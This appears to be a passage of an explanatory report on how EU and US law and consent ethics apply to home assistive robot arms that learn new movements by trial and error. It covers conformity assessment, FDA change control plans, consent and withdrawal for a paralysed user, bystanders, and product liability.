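The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. A high-risk system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the legal requirements. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, makes an exception for systems that keep learning after sale. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. The European Commission's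 *Recital 128* adds that the first assessment must have covered these changes.

This is awkward for trial and error, whose purpose is to find movements that nobody specified. A provider could not list every wrist angle the arm might discover, but it could specify the tasks, the space, the maximum speeds and the tests each new version must pass. Neither text settles whether such limits are specific enough for changes made within them to count as "pre-determined" by the provider.

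Many home robot arms may fall outside the direct reach of most of the AI Act, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from it. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), this makes the Machinery Regulation the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation by 2 August 2028. On the same date, the AI Act's high-risk rules begin to apply to products it still covers directly, such as medical devices. They apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk because of how people use them.

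Article 43(4) is missing from the list of provisions that the Commission has to carry over. Unless the Commission adds something similar, the Machinery Regulation's own test will apply. Under that test, a modification is substantial only if the manufacturer neither foresaw nor planned it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and the machine needs new guards or other protective measures as a result. Taken literally, if the manufacturer planned for the robot to learn, the resulting changes are never substantial, however rough the arm becomes. The manufacturer would still have to meet the general safety requirements.

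A product's AI is high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment and the AI is either the product itself or a safety component. The July amendments exclude AI used solely for automation or convenience from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. A policy that moves an arm over a person in bed could fall under that exception. But if the arm has fixed safety functions, or belongs to the lowest class of medical device, it may not need an outside assessment. Its AI would then not be high-risk, and the Act's main safeguards might not apply even though the robot works within reach of a person's face.

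A change of use can bring new duties. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, warns that a system may move into a higher risk tier when someone applies it to a new purpose. A tidying robot that learns to feed its owner might do so. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act still exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The owner would therefore have no duties under the Act as the robot's "deployer", the person or body that uses it, but a care agency could not rely on that exemption.

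### Approving the learning procedure in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device in advance if the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes the first final guidance on these plans, from December 2024, and suggests that they may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the newer version of that guidance.

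Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the manufacturer can then make each change the plan covers without a new application, while some other changes still require one. Plans are available for all three main routes to market: clearance based on similarity to an existing device, classification of a new type of device, and full approval for the riskiest products.

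In principle, a plan could cover learning on one patient's device. The FDA's 2023 draft guidance distinguished changes to every device from local changes for a particular site or patient. The plan for a bedside arm might allow changes only to how it grips a cup, keep the speed and workspace limits fixed, and require a manikin test before a new version answers requests.

The FDA would have to judge this before anyone knew which bedroom the arm would learn in. It would in effect be approving a learning procedure, so the manufacturer would need to show that the procedure gives safe results in many different rooms. Updating the robot less often would also reduce testing. If each of the 60 versions in the running case needed ten hours of tests with a manikin, 20 hours of practice would require 600 hours of tests. If the untested versions never worked within the user's reach, only the final version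 would need testing, which would take ten hours.

Some arms might have no premarket application to attach a plan to, because the FDA generally exempts simple aids for daily living, such as adapted utensils, from premarket review. An arm that learns may differ enough from these aids to lose the exemption, but a manufacturer would probably want to ask the FDA before relying on that view. An arm that isn't a medical device falls under general consumer product law instead.

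### What a dependent user can agree to

Paralysis doesn't reduce a person's ability to decide. Some people with ALS develop cognitive changes and may need help with the decision. But assuming that disabled people in general can't consent to a learning robot would deny them the freedom others have to accept some risk at home for something they want.

The woman's dependence on the arm is the harder problem. If a company supplies the arm only with practice switched on, she has to choose between allowing practice and waiting for a caregiver each time she wants a drink. She may understand the risks perfectly and still agree because she would lose too much by refusing. Her agreement would mean more if she could refuse practice and keep the arm, with its policy frozen and the same support.

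Price complicates consent, because a discount for letting the robot practice might persuade a poor user to accept a risk that a richer one would refuse. Companies such as Tau offer cheap services partly because homes supply training data. Banning the discount could leave the poorer user unable to afford a robot arm. A reasonable compromise would be to offer the discount only for practice out of everyone's reach.

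She also can't evaluate a movement that nobody has made yet. But she can agree to limits, for example that the arm may practise with an empty plastic cup, at no more than 0.10 m/s, while she is in the living room. The company should ask her again before changing any of them. It should also tell her that a few hard contacts can still happen after a long run of attempts without one.

### Withdrawing without speech or hands

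A person needs to be able to stop an attempt at once, or stop the robot from ever practising again, without anyone's help. If a caregiver switched practice on from a phone that she can't use, she depends on the caregiver to switch it off. EU data protection law requires that withdrawing consent to the use of personal data be as easy as giving it, and the same principle makes sense for consent to a robot's practice movements.

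Depending on the person, the signal could be a long blink, a glance at a marked spot, a puff of air or a twitch of a muscle she controls. A long blink is a good way to end a session, but it is too slow and unreliable to prevent a collision. If an eye tracker recognises 90% of long blinks and its errors are independent, it will miss three in a row only once in 1,000 times. But if each try takes two seconds, an arm moving at 0.10 m/s travels 60 cm during three tries, and glare that hides the first blink will probably hide the next two.

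For practice within her reach, requiring a repeated "yes" would be safer than waiting for a "no". The arm could withdraw after every ten attempts and continue only if she agrees, which comes to 60 questions over 600 attempts. If she falls asleep or the tracker loses sight of her eyes, practice stops. If she refuses, the arm should return to its tested, frozen policy so that she keeps the help she already had.

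A few people, especially in very late ALS, can no longer give a reliable stop signal. The arm should not practise within their reach, no matter who consents. A legal representative could still agree to let it practise in an empty room, where the person doesn't need to signal it to stop.

### Carers, visitors and housemates

The buyer can't consent for other people. A partner who sleeps in the same room bears some of the risk and should be able to veto the robot's practice there. The veto shouldn't cover the woman's ordinary requests for a drink, since she would lose much more than the partner would gain.

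The Machinery Regulation protects every "exposed person", including visitors, but mainly by placing duties on manufacturers. Paid carers may also have rights against their employer, depending on who employs them. The EU's main directive on safety at work excludes domestic servants, and American workplace safety rules have a similar gap for people employed directly by households. An agency may therefore have to assess the risk the arm poses to its carers, while a carer hired by the user herself may have to rely on national or state law.

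At a minimum, the household should tell people before they enter that the arm practises there and that its cameras record. The arm should stop when someone comes in, and a carer should be able to refuse to work beside a practising arm without the user losing her care.

### Research participants and customers

Nanavati and colleagues tested their feeding arm under ethical review, but a customer could live with an arm that learns new movements by trial and error, with no such review.

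| Question | Research participant | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the plan beforehand? | Usually an ethics committee | Often only the manufacturer |
| What does the person agree to? | A described study with stated risks | A sale or rental contract |
| Can the person withdraw? | At any time, without penalty | Depends on the contract and the robot's settings |
| When does it end? | When the study ends | Possibly never |
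| Who pays for an injury? | Depends on the country and the study's insurance | Often the manufacturer, if the product was defective |

American research rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A robot arm learning where one woman keeps her cup hardly fits this definition. Pooling a company's recordings from 1,000 bedrooms comes closer, but the main federal rules mostly cover government-funded research. The FDA's rules for medical device studies apply regardless of who funds the study.

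The EU's July 2026 amendments let member states permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery, under a plan agreed with an authority. The amendments carry over conditions from the AI Act's existing rules on such tests, including informed consent, protection for people who are vulnerable because of a disability, and the right to withdraw at any time. They omit the condition that people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A robot arm's movements would often fail that condition, because people can't undo an injury such as a bruise.

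These protections apply only to tests before the product goes on sale. After that, the arm could make the same attempts beside the same woman, and the law would treat her as a customer. A company could close this gap voluntarily by treating practice within a user's reach as a study, with an outside review, an end date and an independent person the user can contact.

### Who pays after an injury

If the arm tries a new path to the cup and tears the skin on the woman's hand, her claim in the EU would probably be against the manufacturer. A new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes a manufacturer liable for injuries from its defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to learn after sale and the particular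 needs of its intended users.

Under the directive, a manufacturer that sells the arm to people who can't move away has a weak defence if it argues that the arm wasn't defective because it explored as designed and the risk was disclosed. The claim is even stronger if the arm left its defined movement space, because a court must presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. The manufacturer also can't avoid liability by showing that the dangerous behaviour appeared after the sale, if it came from software under the manufacturer's control. A contract can't exclude this liability either, so the woman's consent to the arm's practice would not waive her claim.

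Cases are harder when the arm stayed within every limit but injured unusually fragile skin, or when a caregiver moved a tray without updating the robot's map. A caregiver's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the woman if a defect also contributed to the injury. The caregiver or agency might separately be liable for negligence under national law.

An injured person may have trouble proving her claim, because the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep data on safety decisions for only one year, and solely for the authorities. She generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The new directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence, but this won't help if the company has already deleted it. She may then be unable to show which of the 60 versions of the policy moved the arm. A manufacturer that allows learning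 should keep every version, and a record of when it ran, for as long as a claim is possible.

In many American states, a person claiming that a design was defective has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. Obvious alternatives would be to freeze the policy or have the arm practice in an empty room. If the arm is a medical device, the manufacturer's liability also depends on how the FDA authorized its sale. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that full FDA approval blocks many claims under state law, but clearance based on similarity to an older device generally doesn't. The Court's rulings on these two routes didn't involve a device that had rewritten its own policy under an approved change plan, so it is uncertain how far the manufacturer's protection would extend to a movement the arm learned later.
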